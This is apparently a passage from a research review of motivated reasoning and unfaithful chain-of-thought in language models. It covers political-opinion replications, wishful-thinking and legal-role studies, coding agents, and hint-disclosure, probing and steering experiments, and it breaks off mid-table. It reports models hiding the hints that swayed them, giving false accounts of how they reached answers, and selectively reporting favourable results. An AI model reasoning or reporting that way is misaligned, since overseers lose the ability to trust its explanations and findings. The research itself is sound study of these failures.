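Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the essay-and-choice experiment on a newer model. Some later studies use the term "cognitive dissonance" for different tests. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) gave five models contradictory or changing prompts and looked for hedging, excessive justification and sudden changes of position. Qi and Lerman use the term for how models respond when a message contradicts the models' view of a health claim. Neither study lets a model choose what to argue.

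Even repeating the experiment on GPT-4o could give different numbers. Lehr and colleagues noticed that its ratings of Putin varied between days and between accounts, so they collected one conversation from every condition on the same day and account. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o's answers also varied over time. It gave the utilitarian answer to a moral dilemma in 30% of runs, but in only 14% with the same prompt nine days later. If a replication ran all the conversations with a choice one week and all those without one the next, a change in the model could be mistaken for an effect of choice.

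Newer models may also be less affected by what is already in the conversation. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* compared guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came first and when it came last. The order affected the ratings from both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2.

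## Giving a model a goal or role that favours one conclusion

In the essay experiments, researchers tried to create a preference indirectly by having a model argue for one side. Researchers can also tell the model its goal directly, as psychologists often do with people.

Psychologists may encourage an accuracy goal by asking participants to weigh the evidence even-handedly, or by warning them that they will have to justify their opinions later. They may encourage a directional goal by reminding participants of their core values or telling them which policies their party's leaders support. Researchers can put the same words in a prompt, but a reminder of party loyalty works on voters because they already support a party, and a model may have no such loyalty. Researchers can instead give the model a role that favours one side, such as defence lawyer, but a model that then argues for that side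 may just be following instructions.

### Four political studies without a role

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave models the instructions without assigning them a role. They repeated four studies of American political opinion from 2013 to 2016, which had 8,558 human participants in total. Ten models received the same information and answered the same questions. The researchers planned to collect 3,574 responses from each model, with at least 44 in every condition.

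In one of the four studies, by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, participants rated their support for a 2007 energy law from 1 to 7. Some expected to have to justify their party affiliation (a directional goal), some expected to have to justify their opinion (an accuracy goal), and the rest received neither instruction. Participants also read that the law had the support of their own party, the other party, most of both parties or a few members of both, or they read nothing about support. This made 15 combinations of goal and endorsement. The directional instruction moved people toward their party's position, while the accuracy instruction made no difference.

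The other studies covered fracking and carbon nanotubes, oil drilling and the DREAM Act (an immigration bill), and tax and education proposals. They varied, for example, how politicised the science was and how far apart the parties were.

Pate and colleagues compared models with people using Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are. For any two conditions, the rankings agree if the condition that drew more support from people also drew more from the model. Leaving ties aside,

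**tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs**

so identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0, and opposite ones −1. A dash means that the model gave too few answers:

| Model | Energy law | New technologies | Drilling and DREAM Act | Tax and education |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.529 | 0.499 | −0.258 | 0.189 |
| o3-mini | 0.297 | −0.021 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.029 | – | – | −0.021 |
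| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | – | 0.128 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | −0.200 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.424 | – | – | – |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.297 | – | – | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.201 | 0.306 | 0.314 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.253 | 0.277 | – | – |

Pate and colleagues count none of these as a strong match. Only three results are statistically significant: those for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral on the energy law, and for Qwen2.5-7B on drilling and the DREAM Act.

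GPT-4o mini's tau of 0.529 means that the model put about 76% of the pairs in the same order as people did. The match is closer than it looks because tau tends to be lower than the more familiar Pearson correlation, which would be about 0.74 here if the data followed a bell curve. Tau fell to 0.384 when the prompt also asked for an explanation.

More seriously, tau ranks all the conditions at once, so it mixes the effect of the goal with the effects of everything else that varied. In the technology study, half the conditions were about fracking and half about nanotubes, so the score depends partly on which technology a model prefers. The models also supported both technologies almost unanimously in every condition, which left little variation to rank. A more direct measure would be a model's support with the directional instruction minus its support without it, keeping the endorsement the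 same.

The models' lack of party loyalty could also explain the weak results. Where the original studies split their results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left. But a model can lean left without being motivated to agree with Democratic leaders. When the researchers gave some models demographic profiles that included a party, tau was still below 0.24, though they tried this only on the technology study.

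### When models decline to answer

Eighteen of the 40 comparisons are missing, because Pate and colleagues dropped a model from a study if it failed to give more than 10% of the expected answers in any one condition. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B stayed in all four studies. The results contain no evidence about how Claude Haiku 4.5 compares with people, and very little about Gemini 2.5 Flash.

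In the energy study, whether a model answered depended on the goal in the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only in conditions with the directional instruction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed mostly when the prompt gave no goal. The instructions therefore affected these models in a way that tau can't measure. The remaining answers may also be unrepresentative, like those in a phone survey where the most partisan people hung up.

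Pate and colleagues filled most of the gaps in the data by asking for explanations from the five models that don't reason before answering. This gave them enough data for 17 of the 20 comparisons. None of those 17 showed a significant positive match with people. This is better evidence of a mismatch than the main experiment provides, but only for these five older models.

### Wishful thinking

Wishful thinking means judging an outcome more likely because you want it to happen. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) tested for it by giving models the probability of an event, supposedly based on simulations, and then asking how likely the event was. The event was drawing a blue ball from an urn, a hurricane hitting Florida, or a team winning at football or quidditch, the game from Harry Potter.

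The model answered without a role, as if it were in the situation itself, or as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida. The stories also varied how much the character would want the outcome. In the football story, for example, Taylor could be a die-hard fan of either team or support neither.

Yongsatianchot and Marsella first tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, collecting ten answers per condition. Only Sonnet and DeepSeek clearly raised their probability estimates for outcomes they were supposed to want and lowered them for outcomes they were not supposed to want. Each did so in only one sport, and only in the role of Taylor. The urn task, which produces wishful thinking in people, had no such effect.

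A second experiment used only the urn, with ten models. Telling them to consider human biases and let Taylor's emotions guide them wasn't enough. Three showed a clear effect once the prompt added, "You feel really hopeful about the outcome." The stated probability was 50% in every row of this table:

| Model | Scenario | Estimate when Taylor dreads the outcome | Estimate when Taylor wants it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
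| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Football | 40.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Quidditch | 33.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 3 | Urn, told to be hopeful | 35.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Urn, told to be hopeful | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking | Urn, told to be hopeful | 45.0% | 52.5% |

The hopeful instruction also raised estimates from Opus 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 in a practice round with no money at stake. Taylor had no reason to want a blue ball in that round, so the word "hopeful" seems to have raised the estimates by itself. That effect can't explain why estimates fell when a blue ball would cost Taylor $10,000. In that case, the models had to work out what Taylor would hope for, but an actor playing Taylor would do that too.

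In one other result, DeepSeek V3 may have answered for the wrong team. The commentator gave one quidditch team a 75% chance, but the model, playing a passionate fan of the opposing team, put the first team's chance at 26% on average. That is almost exactly the 25% chance that the commentator's estimate left for the opposing team.

### Legal summaries for different sides

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) gave models roles in which favouring one side is part of the job. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private disputes. The models wrote as a judge, as a lawyer for either side, or without a role, producing 1,600 summaries.

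GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then judged which facts and legal arguments in each decision helped the defendant or plaintiff, which hurt them, and which of these points each summary included. Cho and colleagues calculated

**slant = share of helpful points included − share of harmful points included**

On facts, the defence attorney's summaries slanted toward the defence by 1.2 percentage points according to GPT-4o and 4.1 according to DeepSeek. But the summaries written without a role slanted further in the same direction, by 4.7 and 4.8 points. Subtracting one role's slant from another's gives these differences, in percentage points:

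| Comparison | Facts (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | Legal arguments (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defence attorney minus no role | −3.5 / −0.7 | +1.9 / +2.5 |
| Defence attorney minus prosecutor | +1.1 / +2.2 | +6.8 / +6.9 |
| Plaintiff's attorney minus no role | −1.0 / +2.1 | +7.5 / +4.5 |
| Plaintiff's attorney minus respondent's | +1.6 / +2.5 | +0.6 / −2.4 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because the two attorneys received the same instructions apart from whom they represented, whereas the prosecutor's prompt required attention to evidence on both sides, as Swiss law does. The attorneys' summaries differed by only about two points on facts, and the difference on legal arguments changed direction depending on which of the two models judged it.

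The difference was also small when OpenAI's o3-mini scored o1's summaries for bias from 0 (none) to 10, based on what they left out compared with a neutral expert summary. The attorneys' summaries scored about half a point higher than the judge's, but the judge's averaged 6.5, so the score may mostly reflect what any short summary leaves out.

Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much larger slant. In a sample of ten cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The slant probably lay more in the summaries' arguments than in their choice of facts. The attorneys' prompts included instructions to argue for the client and rebut likely counterarguments, so the models were roughly following instructions.

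### Motive or obedience

A model can write a one-sided argument without believing it, as a lawyer can. The same objection applies to Taylor's optimism and to the desperate finance executive in the investment task.

One way to distinguish motivated reasoning from instruction-following would be to ask a model playing a lawyer for a prediction. The model would be assigned to represent either the plaintiff or the defendant. Before writing anything for its client, it would read the case and estimate, as accurately as possible, the chance that a neutral court would rule for the plaintiff. If the model were only following instructions, its estimate should be the same for both clients. If the estimate still favoured the client, a request for advocacy couldn't be the reason, although the model might be imitating an overconfident lawyer.

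Looking inside the model could help with that remaining possibility. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, some of whose beliefs are now known to be false. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true. A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time but barely changed how the model represented the character's false beliefs. Even training on 300 examples of the character moved that representation by only 0.05 on a scale from false (0) to true (1).

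This suggests that a role mostly changes a model's output, not what it treats as true. But the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues' characters also had outdated beliefs, not something to gain. Probing the two attorneys' views of the same disputed fact would be a more direct test.

Two studies compared giving coding agents a belief with giving them an order, and their results conflict. In both, the agents used survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times in each condition. Describing the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis barely changed its average estimates. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four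 for Codex, increases that could easily be due to chance.

Ordering Claude Code to select the results that best fit the hypothesis raised its count from two to 18, while its estimates stayed about the same. Claude Code changed the conclusion without changing much of the analysis, often by not stating a rule for what would qualify as support. Codex's count rose only from three to five. For Claude Code at least, the order had a far larger effect than an assigned belief.

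In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that giving agents a belief could by itself have a large effect on their results. Their agents, also running in Claude Code but with a different model, received a short paragraph expressing a pro- or anti-immigration view and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as the agents chose which analyses to try next. The gap between the groups' reported estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes.

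Differences in design may explain why the two studies conflict. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Miao's agents also each reported one preferred estimate out of 100, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which would hide selective reporting. Miao's result is harder to attribute to obedience than the legal summaries are, because Miao and colleagues asked for rigour, not advocacy. Still, a paragraph about the agent's political views may implicitly instruct it to act like a partisan.

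### Bias that doesn't match people's

A model that fails to reproduce human motivated reasoning may still be biased. In Pate and colleagues' study of tax and education, every condition used the same arguments, so the political cues shouldn't have affected an impartial reader's ratings. Most models' ratings still varied considerably, but not in the way people's did. Tau would be low both for an unbiased model and for one with its own pattern of bias.

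In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) looked for bias without assigning a role or a goal. Four agents analysed artificial medical records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled either alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination, but the numbers in the records were the same. Before seeing any data, all four agents had rated alcohol the more likely cause.

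The agents could make a tempting mistake, which was to adjust for medical visits and medication that came *after* the exposure. In one set of records, this hid a real harm. In another, it created a false one. The table shows how often each agent chose the mistaken analysis as its final answer, with 50 runs planned per label in each set:

| Agent | Mistake hides a real harm (alcohol / vaccine) | Mistake creates a false harm (alcohol / vaccine) |
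|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

GLM-5.2 made the mistake more often for vaccines when the mistake hid a harm, and more often for alcohol when it made a harm appear. Gemini showed a smaller reversal of the same kind. This is close to the evidence Kunda asked for in the hit-and-run experiment, that someone uses a rule when it helps their side and neglects it when it hurts. Obedience can't easily explain the reversal, because the prompt didn't favour either answer.

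A surprising result deserves extra checking, but whether it is right to adjust for later medical visits doesn't depend on the result of adjusting. The agents' analysis therefore looks biased toward what they already believed. Yang counts protecting a prior belief as motivated reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agents preferred vaccines to be safe or merely expected them to be.

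When the exposure was labelled a vaccine, GLM-5.2 found the real harm in 12% of runs. That rose to 46% when Yang specified which effect to estimate and pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure. When the exposure was labelled alcohol, the model found the harm in every run, with or without these instructions.

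## Reasoning written to support an answer already settled

A model's reasoning can look exactly the same whether it led to the answer or was written to defend it. The agents that analysed medical records seemed to favour methods that gave the result they expected, but each analysis could look like an ordinary attempt to find the truth. Researchers can distinguish the two by planting something that may change the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

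### The same question with and without a hint

In a paired-hint test, a model answers the same multiple-choice question twice, in separate conversations. The second prompt adds a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model chose A without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed its answer. Researchers then look for the hint in the reasoning and calculate

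**disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint / all switches to the hinted answer**

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early version of this test, which Miles Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. As a hint, they rearranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations defended the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

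In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models that reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 newer or comparable models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. Young measured disclosure in two ways, by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the reasoning and by searching for keywords, with three other models judging the unclear cases:

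| Hint | Switches | Disclosed (Claude) | Disclosed (keywords and three judges) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt mark this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
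| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, so there was no added text for the reasoning to mention.)

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as an earlier answer of their own or an expert's opinion, but this depends on the measure. By the keyword method, models disclosed the professor's opinion almost every time. That method counts any mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that mentions the professor's view, works through the problem and then agrees with the professor could easily pass the keyword test and fail Claude's.

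By Claude's figures, disclosure averaged 69.7% across these five hints. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably disclose more. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate in the 2025 study. Young suggests that this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge counted more things as disclosure, and the model may have changed. A model's disclosure rate therefore depends on which hints and which judge are used.

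Models also mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in the reasoning before them. By a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, which a short answer can do without repeating the reasoning. Either way, someone reading only the final answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

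Some switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 11 questions out of 100, but would have switched on four of them after any small change to the prompt. The hint had no influence to disclose in those four cases, so even a model that disclosed every real influence would score only about 64%. This matters most for the claim about an earlier conversation, which produced switches on only about 11% of questions. Young set the temperature to 0, which removes most random variation, but an extra sentence can still change a close decision. A control prompt with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how often this happens.

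### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because a few sentences can't report the vast number of operations a model performs at once. If the hint is missing only because the model can't mention everything, they reason, it should eventually appear when the model answers the same question repeatedly.

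They sampled 128 answers per question from three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of several hinted answers would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 answers, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. When tags or black squares marked the hinted option, taking more samples made little difference.

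The 90% figure sounds more reassuring than it is. If each answer independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

**1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%**

so a model that left out the hint seven times in eight could do just as well. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their measure might simply pick out the favourable runs. They reply that if openness were random, the curves for all the hints would rise in a similar way. But a hint that the models almost never mention would produce a nearly flat curve too.

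Their other experiment is more informative. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that didn't mention it, and attached it to the plain question. They then calculated

**effect through the reasoning = P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the plain reasoning)**

With the professor's hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence even after the hint was removed. The direct effect was measured by adding the hint to the question and keeping the plain reasoning. It was usually larger than the effect through the reasoning when tags gave the answer away, but usually smaller with the black squares.

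These results are evidence against the idea that the answer is fixed in advance and the reasoning has no effect on it. They don't show that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer, because a defence written after the answer was chosen can also be persuasive.

Examining a model's internal computation can sometimes show whether its written reasoning is a rationalisation. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, one of which produced the value 0.8, and arrived at 4. By tracing which internal features influenced which others, the researchers found that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

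A model can give a false account of its reasoning even when nothing has pushed it toward a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

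The most direct attempt to find motivated reasoning with paired hints is by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded the model's answer without a hint, then hinted at every option in turn. They sorted the results into three groups, which are easiest to see with a model that answers A when it has no hint:

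- **Motivated:** the hint says C, and the model switches to C.
- **Resistant:** the hint says C, and the model stays with A.
- **Aligned:** the hint says A, and the model answers A.

Models rarely switched from their original answer to an option other than the hinted one. This is evidence that the hint caused most of the motivated cases, because random switching would also have landed on the other options.

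The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag marking the correct choice, or a prefilled reply in which the model appeared to have already given the answer. The prefilled reply produced the largest share of cases of motivated reasoning, and the tag produced the smallest. The models followed the hint least often on algebra problems, where they could work out the answer, and much more often on common-sense questions. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, switched to the hinted answer more often than the other two.

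Mirtaheri and Belkin put the choice into the conversation as the model's own turn, while Young only told the models that they had once chosen an option. This difference may explain why the prefilled reply had a strong effect but a claim about the model's earlier answer was the weakest of Young's five written hints. Gemma 3 12B's tendency to keep its first answer also depended on having that answer in its context.

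The instructions also differed. The prompt told the model to think step by step after the expert's opinion or the tag, but to explain its reasoning and then give a final answer after the prefilled reply. A model that appeared to have already answered C could reasonably take this as a request to justify C. Some of the prefilled reply's effect may therefore come from the model following that instruction, and using the same instruction after every hint would show how much.

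### Why a switch doesn't reveal a motive

In this experiment, "motivated" is a label for a pair of answers. The label shows that the hint influenced the model, but that influence may have been reasonable, because a hint can be evidence.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a 50% chance of being right and divides the other 50% equally among the three remaining options. An expert who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, picks one of those three. By Bayes' rule,

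**chance that the expert is right = (1/6 × 0.8) / (1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.2/3 + 1/3 × 0.2/3) ≈ 71%**

The probability that the model's own answer is correct falls to about 18%, so it should switch. If the model then argues for the expert's option without mentioning the expert, it has explained its switch poorly, but it hasn't reasoned toward a conclusion it preferred.

Motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense requires a directional goal that distorts how the model treats evidence other than the hint. One could test for this by adding two equally weak arguments to the question, one for the hinted option and one against it. A model that used the hint only as evidence would judge both arguments equally weak, while a model that was defending the hinted option would accept the argument for it and criticize the argument against it.

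Training can give a model something closer to a directional goal. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that rewarding a model for behaviour that its later instructions forbid makes its justifications more strained.

### Predicting the switch before the reasoning starts

If a model settles on the hinted answer first and argues for it afterwards, there should be some trace of this before it writes any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for this trace by training probes on the models' internal activations for one set of questions and testing them on another. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded all reasoning containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

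The probes used the model's state just before the reasoning began to distinguish cases that would turn out to be motivated from all the others, with an AUC of 65% to 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen motivated case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-motivated one, so guessing would give 50%.

So the internal state before any reasoning does help to predict a switch. But this doesn't have to mean that the model has already decided to follow the hint. The probe may only be detecting that the hint disagrees with the answer the model would otherwise have given. Consider a question with four options, where half of the hints toward the other three options succeed. On average, 1.5 of the four hints produce a motivated case, 1.5 a resistant one and one an aligned one. Aligned cases then make up 40% of the non-motivated ones. A probe that recognised every aligned case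 but could only guess between motivated and resistant would score

**0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%**

which is already within the reported range. The probe could also be detecting uncertainty, since a model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to take a hint.

Another of their tests shows that finding a hint in a model's internal state is weak evidence that the model followed it. They trained probes to identify which option the hint had named, using the model's state at the end of its reasoning. The probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, including in cases where the model had not followed the hint.

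Mirtaheri and Belkin also followed this signal through the reasoning in one setting, where Qwen answered questions about academic subjects with an expert's hint. In one of the middle layers, the probe was 99% accurate at the start, fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and climbed back to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. That would fit rationalisation, but also a model that works through the problem and then compares its result with the hint.

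The researchers say they don't know which features the probes rely on, or whether those features help cause the switch. Finding out would require changing the features and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Changing the answer from inside

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with questions that contained no hint. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none specially trained to reason before answering. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible.

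The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the last token before its reasoning. They found the direction that separates states that preceded a "yes" answer from those that preceded a "no", much as Armstrong did with earlier answers. For a new question, the position of the model's state along this direction predicted its final answer.

They also took 50 correct answers per model and task and tested how far they depended on the reasoning. In one version they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and in another they edited it so that it pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models:

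| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed without the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anachronisms | −10.4 to 11.8 points | 98.8–100% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logic | −0.2 to 24.2 points | 68.8–87.8% | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social rules | −1.4 to 2.6 points | 99.3–99.8% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 7.4 to 11.2 points | 80.8–96.1% | 10–52% | 16–54% |

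The social questions are the clearest case of models settling on an answer before they reason. On these questions, reasoning hardly affected accuracy, the answer could be predicted almost perfectly in advance, and removing the reasoning changed almost nothing. The answer was much harder to predict on the logic problems, where reasoning helped some models a great deal.

A model's answer can be predictable early on and still change. Gemma 2 9B's answers about sports could be predicted with an AUC of 95.6%, yet 52% of the correct ones changed when the researchers removed the reasoning. Answers about anachronisms were the most predictable of all for some models, but misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. Cox and colleagues describe these early answers as held "defeasibly", meaning that reasoning can still change them.

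Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction influences the answer by steering, which means pushing the model's internal state along that direction at every token after the prompt. They pushed toward "no" when the model had correctly answered "yes", and toward "yes" when it had correctly answered "no". For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the first. The random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as would be expected if they left the model unable to reason and guessing between two options. Pushing along the answer direction changed more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models.

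The reasoning for these changed answers sometimes contained invented premises. One model normally rated a sports statement about Lionel Messi implausible. After the push, its reasoning described Messi as a basketball player, and it rated the statement plausible. Another model was given the information that a golfer called Mel had finished above Ada. It inferred from this that Ada had finished above Mel, and so rated it plausible that Ada had come first.

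In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then concluded it was plausible that the sports car was the newest of the three.

Cox and colleagues argue that invented premises show the model's reasoning was still intact, since it had to choose falsehoods that would support the new answer. GPT-5 mini classified the steered reasoning, then reclassified a random sample of 200 cases as a consistency check, and 81.5% of the labels stayed the same. In the original classification of that sample, only 47 cases had false premises that supported the conclusion, and 40 had true premises that didn't. In another 108, more than half the sample, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them, which looks more like damaged reasoning than a skilful defence of the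 new answer. The remaining five were classified as sound, presumably by mistake.

The push also continued while the model was writing its final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly. This would explain why a model could reason correctly about the sports car and then contradict itself. Cox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest stopping the push before the final answer. Even with that change, the experiment would show only how a model behaves when researchers force an answer on it. It would not measure how often a model settles on an answer too early by itself.

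The results may not apply to models trained to reason. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the final answer was much less predictable on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than steering in a random direction did. Cox and colleagues think such models do more of their deciding during the reasoning itself.

### The car-wash question

In a much smaller study, *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) examined an answer that a model reaches without any hint or push. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. Driving is the only sensible choice, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving ten times, and made no clear recommendation in the other six. Neither telling the model that the car was parked in the user's driveway nor using thinking mode solved the problem.

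Most of the apparent benefit of thinking mode disappeared when Jo raised the limit on replies from 1,024 tokens to 4,096. Under the lower limit, many of the replies that hadn't recommended walking had been cut off before they reached an answer.

The high error rate doesn't show that the model chose its answer before reasoning, because it may have missed the point of the question, as people do with riddles. In one run, its reasoning briefly mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash, then went on comparing walking and driving as if that didn't matter. Jo tried to measure whether answers came before reasoning, but dropped the measure because the model used as a judge wasn't accurate enough.

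Jo then examined Qwen3-8B with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. Just before Qwen gave its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs where Qwen went on to recommend walking and in 5 of the 6 where it went on to recommend driving. On unrelated topics such as recipes and philosophy, the oracle answered "walk" only 17% of the time.

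This suggests that Qwen leans toward walking by default and occasionally overrides that default. But the signal can't be a commitment to walk, because it is at least as common before the opposite answer. The unrelated topics are also a weak control, because the oracle may be responding to the idea of a short trip. A better comparison would be a passage about a 100-metre journey that doesn't ask for a decision. Jo calls these results preliminary because they come from so few runs. The oracle was very sensitive to wording. When it already had access to the beginning of a recommendation to walk, it identified the recommendation in only 2 of 16 runs if Jo asked what answer the model was going to give, but in 11 if Jo asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive".

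### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

All of these methods look for a settled answer in individual cases. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a pattern across many questions. Its method needs no hints or correct answers, so it also works on matters of opinion.

The test relies on the rule that, if you are rational, you shouldn't expect your own belief to rise or fall on average. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance of rain and are about to check a forecast that will either raise this to 90% or lower it to 30%. You must expect the higher figure two-thirds of the time, because 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%. If you expected to end up above 70% on average, you should already believe more than 70%. Probability theorists call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its current one, a martingale.

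He and colleagues measure a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning and fit a straight line to the changes:

**change in belief = intercept + *M* × starting belief**

The slope, *M*, is the Martingale Score. For a rational reasoner it should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, a pattern that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Here is a small example with four questions:

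| Starting belief | Change in an entrenched model | Change in a model with no such pattern |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | −6 points | +10 points |
| 40% | −2 points | −10 points |
| 60% | +2 points | −10 points |
| 80% | +6 points | +10 points |

The average starting belief is 50%. To find the slope, multiply each belief's distance from 50 by its change, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances. For the entrenched model, this gives

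***M* = (180 + 20 + 20 + 180) / (900 + 100 + 100 + 900) = 0.2**

For the other model, the top line is −300 + 100 − 100 + 300 = 0, so *M* is zero even though its beliefs moved further.

A zero slope doesn't guarantee rationality. A model that raised every belief by ten points would also have a zero slope, because the whole change would appear in the intercept.

He and colleagues tested six models on three tasks: forecasting real events, judging opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper on the basis of its reviews. These are the scores for step-by-step reasoning without any special instructions:

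| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
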